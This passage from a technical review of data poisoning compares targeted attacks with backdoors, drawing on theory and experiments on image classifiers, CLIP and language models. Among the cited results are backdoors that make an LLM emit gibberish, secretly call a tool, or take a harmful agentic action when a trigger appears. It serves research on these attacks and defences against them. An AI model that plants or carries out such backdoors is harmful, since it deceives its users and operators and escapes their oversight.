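| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

With one carrier, the classifier splits the weight evenly between the trigger and the carrier's own peculiarity, and the trigger fails on the unseen input. With four, the trigger works, because a single weight on it serves every carrier, whereas each peculiarity needs its own weight. Ten copies of the *same* stamped carrier would impose the same condition ten times and leave the weights at 1 and 1. Of the two attacks by Carlini and Terzis, one repeats a single input and the other stamps the trigger on many different ones.

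### Carriers that already fit the label

The carriers' other features must also not already predict the attacker's label. Turner and colleagues stamped the trigger only on images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class and left their labels unchanged. Even when they stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The attack also fails in the linear example, where a stamped plus example at (1, 1) already scores 1 when $w=(1,0)$, so the trigger gets no weight.

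Turner and colleagues then made the carriers harder to recognize. Before adding the trigger, they changed the pixels slightly to mislead a separate network, while keeping the label believable to a person. With 75 such carriers, the success rate passed 50% for half the classes. The loss on the carriers without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so the network was fitting these images by the trigger and had not learned to recognize their content. When they added the trigger to all 5,000 images of a class, the network relied on it so heavily that it misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was missing.

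Adding random noise was a less reliable way to make the carriers harder to classify, since a little noise helped the attack but a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a very noisy carrier has hardly any content for the trigger to overcome, so the network learns only a weak link between trigger and label, which fails on clear test images. In the linear example, a blank carrier at (0, 1) gives the trigger a weight of 1, while a carrier at (−1, 1), whose content indicates a class other than its label, gives it 2. Mislabelled carriers are therefore the most effective kind, because their content is evidence against the label.

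### A backdoor from one poison

A single poison planted the backdoor in the first version of the linear example. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poison can be enough much more generally, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ and adds one training example, $x_p=r\,u$, labeled plus. This poison is the trigger alone, with no carrier. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of $x_p$ to a test input.

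The attacker has to know a few general facts: the number of training examples $n$, a limit $R$ on the length of any input, the learning algorithm and its settings, the type of model, and a limit $B$ on the size of the model's scores. For a linear classifier $f$, the theorem assumes that training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|f\|^2+C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,f\cdot x_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for plus and −1 for minus, and $C$ sets how much the errors count against the length of $f$. Let $\tau$ be a bound on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any clean training example. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything, so $\tau$ can be small. If

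$$r>\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big),$$

then with high probability the classifier gives the attacker's label to *every* clean input after the attacker adds $B\,x_p$ to it.

The proof is short. Suppose training ended with a score below 1 for the poison. The poison would still pull $f$ in its own direction, with a force of $Cr^2$. The clean examples could pull back with at most $Cn\tau Rr$, and the penalty on the length of $f$ with less than 1. When $r$ exceeds the bound, the poison's pull is stronger, so $f$ could still improve and training has not in fact ended. The final score of the poison must therefore be at least 1. For any clean input $x$, whose score is at least $-B$, it follows that

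$$f\cdot(x+B\,x_p)=f\cdot x+B\,(f\cdot x_p)\ge -B+B=0 .$$

The bound on $r$ is very conservative, because it covers the case where all the clean examples counteract the poison at once. By our estimate, for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 it would require a poison more than 4,000 times as long as the longest image. A much smaller $r$ is enough if the clean data have no component in the poison's direction, as with the second coordinate in the worked example. Then $\tau$ is 0, any $r$ above $1/\sqrt C$ works with certainty, and Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned classifier classifies every clean input as the clean classifier would. They also prove a version for linear regression, in which the attacker can force a chosen numerical output but needs to query the trained model to set the strength of the patch.

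The result for neural networks covers networks of any depth built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It also assumes that the layers are wide and have no constant terms, that the weights start at random values, and that training moves them only a limited distance. Under these assumptions, the trained network gives a long enough poison its label with high probability. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must also know how quickly the network's output can change near the poison.

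Without constant terms, multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$ too. Therefore

$$f(x+\alpha x_p)=\alpha\, f\!\left(x_p+\frac{x}{\alpha}\right).$$

As $\alpha$ grows, $x/\alpha$ shrinks, and the input on the right approaches the poison, which the network labels plus. The patch works by being much larger than the carrier. We think the proof therefore requires the network to have learned only the label plus for one point and its surroundings. The set of affected inputs is still open-ended, because the attacker can bring any input close to that point, up to scale.

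Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, including spam emails, phishing websites, MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every test input with the patch, and accuracy on clean inputs fell only modestly, if at all. On CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell vehicles from animals, the poison was no longer than an ordinary image, but the patch was about four times as long as the longest image. A patched input was therefore at least three times as long as any real one. They did not try to hide the attack, and a simple check of input length would probably catch this patch.

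The number of poisons does not distinguish backdoors from targeted attacks, because feature collision, a targeted attack, also needed only one poison when the victim trained just the last layer.

### What makes a constant trigger work

Most backdoors add a modest-sized trigger to ordinary inputs. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) worked out what determines whether these attacks succeed when the trigger is constant, meaning that it adds the same vector $\eta$ to every input. In their model, the attacker adds the trigger to a share $\rho$ of the training examples and changes their labels. They count an attack as successful if, as the training data grow, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

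Let $r_{poi}$ be the model's expected error on data with the same mix of clean and poisoned examples as its training data. Let $h$ be the chance that a clean input lies further from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction, than a quarter of the trigger's length (for whichever class makes this chance larger). For a loss such as the absolute error, and a trigger that does not point too strongly from one class towards the other, the expected error on triggered inputs satisfies

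$$r_{bd}\le\frac{1}{\rho}\big(r_{poi}+K\,h\big),$$

where $K$ is a constant. The bound for clean inputs is the same with $1-\rho$ in place of $\rho$. Success thus depends on the share of poisoned data, on the length and direction of the trigger, and on how the clean data are distributed. A good trigger moves inputs to a region where clean inputs are rare, so that the model can give that region a new label without spoiling its other answers.

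The best direction for a trigger of fixed length is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If there is a direction in which the data do not vary at all, a trigger of any length works. Gu and colleagues' bright pixel was such a trigger, because it was in a corner that they had checked was dark in every clean digit. Photographs rarely have a pixel that never changes, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this similarity to derive a faint trigger of alternating light and dark pixels, which stands out from natural variation.

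Wang and colleagues tested the theory with small square patches in the corner of images. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 51% of the time when the patch had a brightness of 1 on a scale of 255, and 99% of the time when it had a brightness of 30. On MNIST with a faint patch, the success rate rose from 41% with 0.1% of the data poisoned to 92% with 1%. Accuracy on clean images barely fell until most of the data were poisoned. The theory assumes that poisoned data are as easy to learn as clean data, and it does not establish whether an attack can succeed as the poisoned share shrinks towards zero. The one-poison theorem shows that it can for the models the theorem covers, if the attacker can use a long enough patch.

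Strengthening a trigger only during training can make an attack less effective. In the linear example, a poison at $(-1,s)$ gives the trigger a weight of $2/s$. With $s=4$ the weight is 0.5, so a test trigger of strength 1 adds only 0.5 to the score and no longer flips the input at −1.5. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that for a broad class of linear models with a fixed test trigger, the trigger's weight peaks at a certain training strength and then declines. Very weak training triggers also fail, because they change the model too little. The attack's success rate followed the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, who strengthen the trigger in both training and testing.

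Linear theory also overstates how strong a trigger has to be. In a linear model, the poisons tilt the classifier towards the trigger in proportion to $\rho s$, and the trigger moves an input a distance $s$ in that direction, so the total push is proportional to $\rho s^2$. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisons therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same push. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a model with one added unit that responds to the square of the input along some direction. When that direction lines up with the trigger, the push grows as $\rho s^4$, so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

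They assumed a fixed direction for the unit, but when they let training choose it, its overlap with the trigger reached 60–95% of the maximum. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and clothing images, a weaker trigger was enough for networks that could change their features than for networks with frozen features, whatever the share of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues had already found signs of such trigger detectors. In their digit network, some first-layer filters seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had no such filters in the first layer, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (a layer that scans for local patterns) became active only when the trigger sticker was present.

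## The case that one is an exception and the other a rule

In the linear example, what the classifier learned depended on what the poisons had in common. The poisons in a mislabelled targeted attack share a whole photograph, while those in a backdoor share only a mark. If the two attacks differ in kind for this reason, a backdoor should need more poisons, because the mark must appear on enough different inputs for the model to rely on it alone. A backdoor should also cause errors on marked inputs that otherwise look nothing like the poisons, while a targeted attack should cause errors only on inputs similar to its poisons.

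### One photograph or one pair of glasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, drew much the same distinction. They wanted a face-recognition network to mistake an intruder for somebody else, and they called whatever the intruder shows the network a key. The key can be one particular photograph (an input-instance key) or something that can appear in any photograph, such as a pair of glasses (a pattern key). They call both attacks backdoors, but the one that uses an input-instance key is in effect targeted poisoning.

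Their data held about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In the attack with a single photograph $k$, they allowed for the small differences that a camera introduces, so the network was supposed to give the wrong name to every image in the set

$$\Sigma(k)=\{\,\text{clip}(k+\delta)\;:\;-5\le\delta_j\le 5\ \text{for every } j\,\}.$$

Here $\delta$ shifts each colour value of each pixel by up to 5, and clip keeps the results between 0 and 255. Chen and colleagues drew five images from this set, labelled them with another person's name, and trained a nine-layer network from scratch on all the data. They then tested it on the photograph itself and on 20 newly drawn images from the set. In ten repetitions, the network gave the wrong name every time, with almost complete confidence.

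In the pattern-key attack, the poisons were photos of different people with a picture of glasses pasted onto their faces, all labeled with the same wrong name. With 57 such poisons, the network gave that name to about 90% of the test faces that had the glasses. Since 57 poisons can show at most 57 of the 1,283 people, most of these errors must have involved people who never appeared with the glasses in the training data. All of them did appear there without the glasses, under their own names.

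Five friends of the researchers also posed in real glasses. For each friend, Chen and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the other four, along with digitally edited faces, and tested it on the friend they had left out. With real sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave a 100% success rate for two friends, but the rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The error therefore spread to new faces, though not equally well to all.

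Another version of the attack blended a cartoon or a random pattern faintly over the whole face. When the network was later shown the pattern without a face, it always gave the attacker's label, as it would if it had learned a rule about the pattern.

To check that the attacks were precise, they also tried wrong keys, using a different photograph in the first attack and different glasses or patterns in the second. The success rate was 0% in both attacks, so this result doesn't separate an exception from a rule. It does show that the network had learned about those particular glasses rather than glasses in general, so a rule can apply to almost any carrier and still require a specific trigger.

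The wrong-key test also does not show how far the photograph's error spread. Chen and colleagues do not report results separately for other photographs of the same person. Their test set had ten images of each person, so misclassifying all ten images of one person would have lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the variation between poisoned networks.

The result of the single-photograph attack fits an exception that covers near copies of the photograph, although the paper that presents the attack explains it as generalization. The paper argues that a large network can fit its training data and should then do well on new data from the same distribution. The poisons and the test images both come from $\Sigma(k)$, the set of noisy copies of the photograph, so what the network learns from five copies carries over to the rest. But this is generalization over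 a very small set, and a network that had simply stored the photograph would presumably also recognize it through faint noise.

### The same procedure on CLIP

The two attacks by Carlini and Terzis on a CLIP model come closer to a controlled comparison. Let $C$ be a set of captions about the attacker's category, $x'$ the target photograph, and $x_i\oplus bd$ an ordinary photograph $x_i$ with the checkerboard patch. The two sets of poisons are

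$$P_{\text{target}}=\{(x',c):c\in C\},\qquad P_{\text{backdoor}}=\{(x_i\oplus bd,\,c):c\in C\}.$$

For roughly similar success (40% and 50%), the targeted attack needed three poisons and the backdoor about 300.

The two attacks also used different captions, so the comparison is less clean than the formulas suggest. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with standard descriptions of each category, such as "a photo of a basketball", and the captions in the targeted attack could be these same descriptions. For the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis used only captions from the training data that mentioned the category, and some of these were misleading, such as one describing a basketball hoop with no net on the side of a rural home.

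The two attacks also differ in how much their poisoned images have in common. Copies of a photograph share every pixel, while the backdoor images share only a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 0.5%. The model might need fewer copies of the photograph because a whole photograph is easier to recognize. When Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the patch, a 2 by 2 patch did not work, a 4 by 4 patch did, and a 16 by 16 patch worked better still. A 32 by 32 patch worked no better, so enlarging the patch probably wouldn't let the backdoor work with as few poisoned images.

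The biggest difference is that the target was in the training data. The 40% is how often the model gave the attacker's answer for a photograph it had trained on, while the 50% comes from patched photographs that were not among the poisons. Carlini and Terzis therefore explain the targeted attack by overfitting, the tendency of models to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. This supports the idea that the error was an exception, but the experiment tested only the backdoor on photographs other than those used to plant it. Testing the targeted attack on a second photograph of the same object would have been fairer.

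Their further experiments on the patch give better evidence that the model learned a rule, because the patch brought the embeddings of unrelated photographs close together. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that CLIP uses to match images with captions. Two unrelated photographs normally have a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 is the maximum. After training on 300 poisons, pairs of unrelated photographs with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78.

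With 75 poisons, a patch that was always in the same corner clearly affected the embeddings, while a patch in random positions had almost no effect. With more than about 300 poisons, random positions gave the much stronger attack, and it worked wherever the patch was at test time. The model needed more poisons when they were more varied, but it then learned something broader. The exception-and-rule view predicts this trade-off, although here it appears *within* backdoors. A photograph, a patch in a fixed corner and a patch anywhere could be three points on one scale, in which case the attacks would differ in degree.

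### What the number of poisons shows

In both papers, a trigger needed at least ten times as many poisons as a single photograph, but this does not hold generally. Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a larger network, retraining only its last layer. Five poisons were again enough for a single photograph. A random pattern used as a trigger needed 11 to succeed 99.9% of the time, while a fainter cartoon pattern needed 1,154 to reach 93%. The choice of trigger and its strength therefore changed the number of poisons about a hundredfold, far more than the tenfold gap between glasses and a photograph.

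A targeted attack can need more poisons than a backdoor if its poisons must be correctly labelled. Gradient matching needed about 500 correctly labelled poisons to attack one target in a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, but Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor using about 75 mislabelled images from the same dataset. Peinemann and colleagues proved that a single poison can plant a backdoor in linear models and some ReLU networks. They also cite experiments in which one doctored document planted a backdoor in a retrieval model, which finds documents that match a query.

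Dataset size can also create a false gap between the two kinds of attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced Convex Polytope, a targeted attack, with five poisons in a training set of 500 images, and a clean-label backdoor with 500 poisons in a training set of 50,000. The attacks succeeded 88% and 86% of the time. The backdoor used a hundred times as many poisons, but poisons made up 1% of the data in both cases. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't recommend comparing percentages either, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage still depends on the size of the dataset. They also say that the difference between misclassifying one input and misclassifying a whole class "is not essential", since an attacker without a trigger could target a collection of images.

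Even when the trigger and the number of poisons are fixed, a backdoor's success on new inputs depends heavily on which poisons the attacker uses. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared equal-sized sets of poisons drawn from the same pool, in three backdoor attacks on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Success rates on new inputs ranged from 3% to 80%. Testing a single random set therefore gives a poor estimate of how many examples a model needs to learn a rule.

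In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poison was the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The poisons were meant to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisons but succeeded with 250 on every model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 poisons made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

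The gibberish was different in every poison, and the researchers tested the models on openings they had not trained on, so a model could not pass by reciting a stored document. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, and success again depended mainly on how many poisons it had trained on. They also tried similar phrases, a version of Chen and colleagues' wrong-key test. These mostly failed to trigger the switch, although the model was less precise straight after training on batches containing only poisons. Further training on clean text quickly restored its precision.

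The same was true in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when Souly and colleagues raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Carlini and Terzis had found something similar on CLIP, where 300 patched photographs worked about equally well among 50,000 examples and among 3 million. With 75 photographs, the attack weakened only once the data passed a million examples.

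A near-constant number of poisoned examples makes sense if the clean data contain nothing that contradicts the planted link. In the linear example, adding a thousand clean inputs without the trigger would leave the trigger's weight unchanged. It would also leave the weight on a feature unique to the target unchanged, so a constant number doesn't prove that the model learned a rule. The evidence on single targets is thin. Carlini and Terzis found that 15 copies of a target among 15 million photographs succeeded 20% of the time, while three copies among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time. This might mean that more clean data weaken a targeted attack, but the two collections also differed in other ways.

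Seddik and Seddik link the near-constant number of poisons to feature learning. In their model, a smaller share of poisons requires a stronger trigger, and feature learning reduces the extra strength needed. Large datasets are therefore less of an obstacle, but the model does not predict that exactly the same number of poisons will work with the same trigger as the dataset grows.

The number of poisons required also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call a software tool when a trigger appears. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisons reached a 90% success rate, even when poisons made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisons again mattered more than their share of the data. A conditional rule also needs clean examples, which teach the model when not to act. When there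 were at least as many clean examples as poisons, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models called the tool on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisons outnumbered clean examples, the models tended to call it without the trigger as well.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a still harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the first stage of a language model's training to make it carry out a harmful action after several later stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisons and a rare phrase as the trigger, the model did so on only 1.4% of prompts, even when given 32 tries at each. So 250 poisons are not enough for every backdoor.

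The number of poisons is therefore weak evidence that the two attacks differ in kind. It varies with the trigger, the labels, the behaviour and the choice of poisons, and some of these variations are larger than the gap between the two attacks.

### Rules and exemplars

Psychology experiments on how people sort things into categories suggest a more direct test. People who use a rule look only at the features needed to tell the categories apart, while people who use exemplars compare a new item with remembered examples on many features and pick the category whose examples it most resembles. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) turned this distinction into a test for machine-learning models.

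In their illustration, a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle each called a "fep". It then has to name a green circle. The feps come in both shapes, so a learner that uses a rule infers that colour determines the name and answers "dax". A learner that uses exemplars has support for both answers, because the green circle has the colour of the dax and the shape of one of the feps.

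Backdoor data can have the same structure, although this is an inference from the work of Dasgupta and colleagues, who do not discuss backdoors. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to images of cats and labels them "ship", and later adds the trigger to an image of a frog.

| Image | Content | Trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training image | Cat | No | Cat |
| Clean training image | Frog | No | Frog |
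| Poison | Cat | Yes | Ship |
| Test image | Frog | Yes | ? |

The trigger takes the place of colour and the animal takes the place of shape. A learner that has picked up the rule answers "ship", while one that weighs all the pixels equally should answer "frog", because the test image matches the clean frogs in everything but a small patch and shares only that patch with the poisons. Networks with working backdoors answer "ship". In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the network likewise recognised over a thousand people without the glasses but misnamed them when the glasses appeared.

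This is probably the best argument that a trigger is a rule, but Dasgupta and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks tend to use exemplars. In one experiment, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative. When no training review contained the word "film", the network classified new reviews containing it correctly 84% of the time. When the word appeared in training, but only in some reviews of one sentiment, accuracy on reviews of the other sentiment that contained it fell to 30%. The network could have fitted its training data without using the word, but the word still affected its classifications. Experiments on photographs of faces gave a similar result, even for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn.

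They also found that networks rely more on features that are easy to learn. When the word "film" and a review's sentiment predicted the label equally well in training but conflicted in a test, the network's prediction matched the word about 80% of the time. The word acted much like a trigger, so a network that compares exemplars could also produce a backdoor, provided its measure of similarity gives the trigger enough weight.

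A simple calculation shows how much weight that would take. Suppose each training image votes for its own label, and its vote shrinks exponentially with its difference from the test image. Let a mismatch in the trigger count as a difference of $w$, and a mismatch in the animal as a difference of $c$. Ignoring images that differ in both respects, the triggered frog gets

$$n_{\text{frog}}\,e^{-w}\ \text{votes for frog}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{\text{poison}}\,e^{-c}\ \text{votes for ship},$$

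where $n_{\text{frog}}$ and $n_{\text{poison}}$ are the numbers of clean frogs and poisons. "Ship" wins if

$$w-c>\ln\frac{n_{\text{frog}}}{n_{\text{poison}}}.$$

With 5,000 clean frogs and 75 poisons, the right-hand side is about 4.2. If similarity weights all pixels equally, the backdoor fails because $w$ is much smaller than $c$. The backdoor works if $w$ exceeds $c$ by more than 4.2, even though the model only compares images.

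With fixed weights, this model also predicts that 20 times as many clean frogs would require 20 times as many poisons. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisons needed is nearly constant, which counts against that version. But a network that adjusts its weights during training could make up the difference by raising $w$ by only about 3. The objection therefore survives if the network learns how much the trigger matters, but it is much weaker. Dasgupta and colleagues treat rules and exemplars as two ends of a continuum that depends on how many features the learner uses, and a learner whose comparisons depend almost entirely on one trigger is close to the rule end.

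The two accounts still differ in one prediction. If the network compares exemplars, a trigger should work less well on carriers that differ more from the poisons, whereas under a pure rule it should work equally well on all carriers. The uneven results for the five friends in sunglasses suggest that the carrier does matter. But variation in the trigger itself can matter very little. Hu and colleagues used different file paths as triggers, all containing the same company name. Their largest model evidently learned what the paths had in common, since it produced the harmful action on 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisons and 92.0% of prompts with paths it had never seen.

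The other half of the view, that a targeted error is an exception, does less well on the same test. Similarity is enough to explain the label of Chen and colleagues' single photograph, because a new noisy copy closely resembles the five poisons in every respect. But a clean-label target can look like its own class and unlike the poisons. In the network that Geiping and colleagues examined, the poisons did not collide with the target in feature space either, yet the target got their label. As with the triggered frog, overall resemblance to a stored example does not explain that target's label.

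## The case that both are memorized in spare capacity

A second view explains poisoning by the spare capacity a model has after learning its real task, rather than by what the poisons have in common. In the linear example, the clean data left the weight on the trigger coordinate unused, and the backdoor used it. Manoj and Blum defined a general measure of spare capacity and proved that, within their framework, a backdoor is possible exactly when there is some.

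### Memorization capacity

Their learner chooses from a fixed class of classifiers $\mathcal H$, such as all linear classifiers, and takes one that makes no errors on the training data if there is one. The true labeller $h^*$ belongs to the class, and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The class can memorize $k$ sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$, which must be non-empty and must not overlap, if for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ it contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

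$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1 .$$

The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant because an ordinary input has zero probability of falling in any of them. If a set had positive probability, some choice of labels would force errors on ordinary data, which the second condition forbids.

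In the linear example, the inputs with the trigger form one irrelevant set. A large positive second weight makes the classifier label them all plus, a large negative one makes it label them all minus, and neither changes any clean score. More generally, if inputs have $d$ coordinates but the clean data lie in a flat $s$-dimensional subspace, are bounded, and keep some distance from the true boundary, then the capacity of linear classifiers is at least $d-s$. A hundred pixels that are black in every clean image would therefore give a capacity of at least 100.

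The capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, and the class could label a collection of one point from each memorized set in every possible way.

### When a backdoor is possible

Take every ordinary input outside the attacker's class $t$ and add a trigger to it. If the class $\mathcal H$ can memorize the resulting set on top of $h^*$ for at least one permitted trigger, then a backdoor attack exists. The theorem assumes two classes that are both reasonably common, a trigger that leaves true labels unchanged, and the error-free learner described above. The attacker needs

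$$m\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\Big(\text{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

mislabelled carriers, where $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then gives the label $t$ to at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs. A capacity of $k$ for such sets lets the attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

Conversely, if the capacity for these sets is zero, no attack can succeed. A successful attack needs the model to mislabel almost all triggered inputs and almost no ordinary inputs. This is possible only if the triggered inputs have zero probability among ordinary data, and then they form a set that the class can label either way.

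Manoj and Blum give an example with zero capacity. The classifiers are linear with boundaries through the origin, and the data fill a solid convex region, such as a ball. Any classifier other than $h^*$ has a tilted boundary and mislabels the wedge of ordinary inputs between the two boundaries, so no classifier can contain a backdoor and still agree with $h^*$ on ordinary data. The same kind of classifier had spare capacity when the data were flat, so capacity depends on the data as well as on the model.

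A learner can also limit its spare capacity by using only part of its hypothesis class. Suppose a linear classifier must score every clean example at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and that the clean data allow a margin of $\gamma$, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A weight vector $w$ of length $1/\gamma$ is enough to fit the clean data. A trigger of length $\ell$ must raise a negative input's score from at most −1 to at least 1, which requires $\|w\|\ge 2/\ell$. If the learner only allows weight vectors of length up to $1/\gamma$, any trigger shorter than $2\gamma$ fails. Manoj and Blum use this argument to show that such a learner cannot fit its training data when the data contain enough poisoned examples with triggers no longer than $\gamma$, which would alert its owner.

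### Why the number of poisons matters

The formula for $m$ does not include the number of clean examples. The proof treats the training data as two samples, one of ordinary inputs and one of triggered inputs. The learner fits both without error, and each sample separately guarantees good accuracy on new inputs of the same kind. Ignoring the constant, a class with a VC dimension of 10 needs about 292 poisons for a 95% success rate with 99% confidence. This number is the same for ten thousand clean examples as for ten million, so the attack works even as the poisoned fraction approaches zero.

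If the clean data included many triggered images with their true labels, however, there might be no classifier in the class that fits all the data. The learner would then have to trade off errors on those images against errors on the poisoned ones, so the fraction of poisoned examples would matter.

The theorem is about triggered inputs that the learner has never seen. In this theory, memorizing a set means giving all its members the same label, whether or not they were in the training data. Manoj and Blum distinguish this notion from Feldman and Zhang's, which scores individual training examples.

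### A set with one member

The definition allows a memorized set to be a single point, as in one of Manoj and Blum's proofs. There, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch labels at most $d$ times along the line. If the true labels switch $s$ times, the classifier has $d-s$ spare switches and can use each pair of them to give one point the opposite label. With $d=10$ and $s=4$, it can do this to three points. Each point has zero probability, so relabeling them doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary data.

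This suggests that both attacks work the same way, although that is an inference, since Manoj and Blum apply their theory only to backdoors. On this reading, the model memorizes the set $\{x^t\}$ in targeted poisoning and the set of all triggered inputs in a backdoor attack, and the two sets differ only in size. One mislabelled copy of the target covers the first set completely, but the second is varied, so it takes more poisoned examples to represent it. The difference between three poisons for targeted poisoning and 300 for a backdoor in the CLIP experiments would then reflect the size of the set rather than a difference in kind.

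Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give this some formal support. They study a game in which the attacker changes a classifier directly instead of poisoning its data. They speak of a backdoor and a trigger, but their trigger is one input drawn at random from the ordinary distribution, which makes it a target in the sense used here. The altered classifier must get that input wrong and may differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender sees a classifier and an input, and has to tell whether the input is the planted error. With unlimited computing time, the best defender succeeds with probability

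$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of classifiers and $\Theta$ hides constant factors. To see why flexibility helps the attacker, suppose ordinary inputs are equally likely to be any of $d$ points that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker can flip one label and leave the rest alone, which changes only $1/d$ of the distribution, and the other labels give no hint that anything is wrong. So a single planted error also needs capacity of some kind.

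The VC dimension counts a model class's freedom to relabel ordinary inputs, while memorization capacity counts only its freedom to change labels outside them. Linear classifiers on a solid ball of data have no memorization capacity, so no backdoor is possible, but a targeted attack can still succeed. If the attacker relabels every training example in a thin wedge beside the true boundary, a tilted boundary fits the data perfectly and mislabels any target inside the wedge. (This construction is an inference from the example and does not appear in the papers.) The attack also changes the label of every other input in the wedge, so it does not memorize the target as a one-member set. It also requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the data.

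Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that the poisoned fraction of the training data matters for targeted attacks in general. Their attacker knows which ordinary input the learner will be tested on and may replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples. When some classifier in the class $\mathcal H$ fits the clean labels perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to $\text{VC}(\mathcal H)\cdot\eta$, where $\text{VC}(\mathcal H)$ is the VC dimension of the class.

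A simple example shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose ten rare kinds of input each make up 0.1% of the data, and their labels are unrelated. An attacker who can replace slightly more than 0.1% of the examples can remove every example of the target's kind, so the learner has to guess the target's label. Rare kinds make up 1% of test inputs, and the learner guesses wrong on about half of them, so the error is about 0.5%. In a data set a hundred times larger, the attacker would have to replace a hundred times as many examples.

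The contrast with Manoj and Blum's result is not quite fair, because the two theories assume different learners. Hanneke and colleagues consider the best possible learner, and the one they construct takes a vote among classifiers trained on parts of the data. When poisons are scarce, most parts contain none. Such a vote would probably weaken a rare trigger too, while a learner that fits its training data without error might well memorize a single mislabelled target in a huge data set. The choice of learner, rather than the type of attack, therefore explains part of why one result depends on the number of poisons and the other on their fraction.

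The influence of ordinary labels is easiest to see when labels are noisy. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) reduce this case to guessing a coin toss. The learner sees $n$ tosses of a coin and must predict one more, and the attacker, who knows the answer, may alter a fraction $\eta$ of the tosses. With 1,000 tosses and $\eta=1\%$, the attacker can change ten. If the learner predicts the majority result and 700 tosses came up heads, those ten changes make no difference. They matter only when the coin is nearly fair. A good learner's prediction must change from tails to heads as the coin's probability of heads rises from about $\tfrac12-\sqrt\eta$ to $\tfrac12+\sqrt\eta$, here from 40% to 60%. Somewhere in that range, a shift of size $\eta$ changes the prediction with a probability of about $\sqrt\eta$, which the attacker exploits. For a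 class with VC dimension $d$, the unavoidable extra error grows as $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors.

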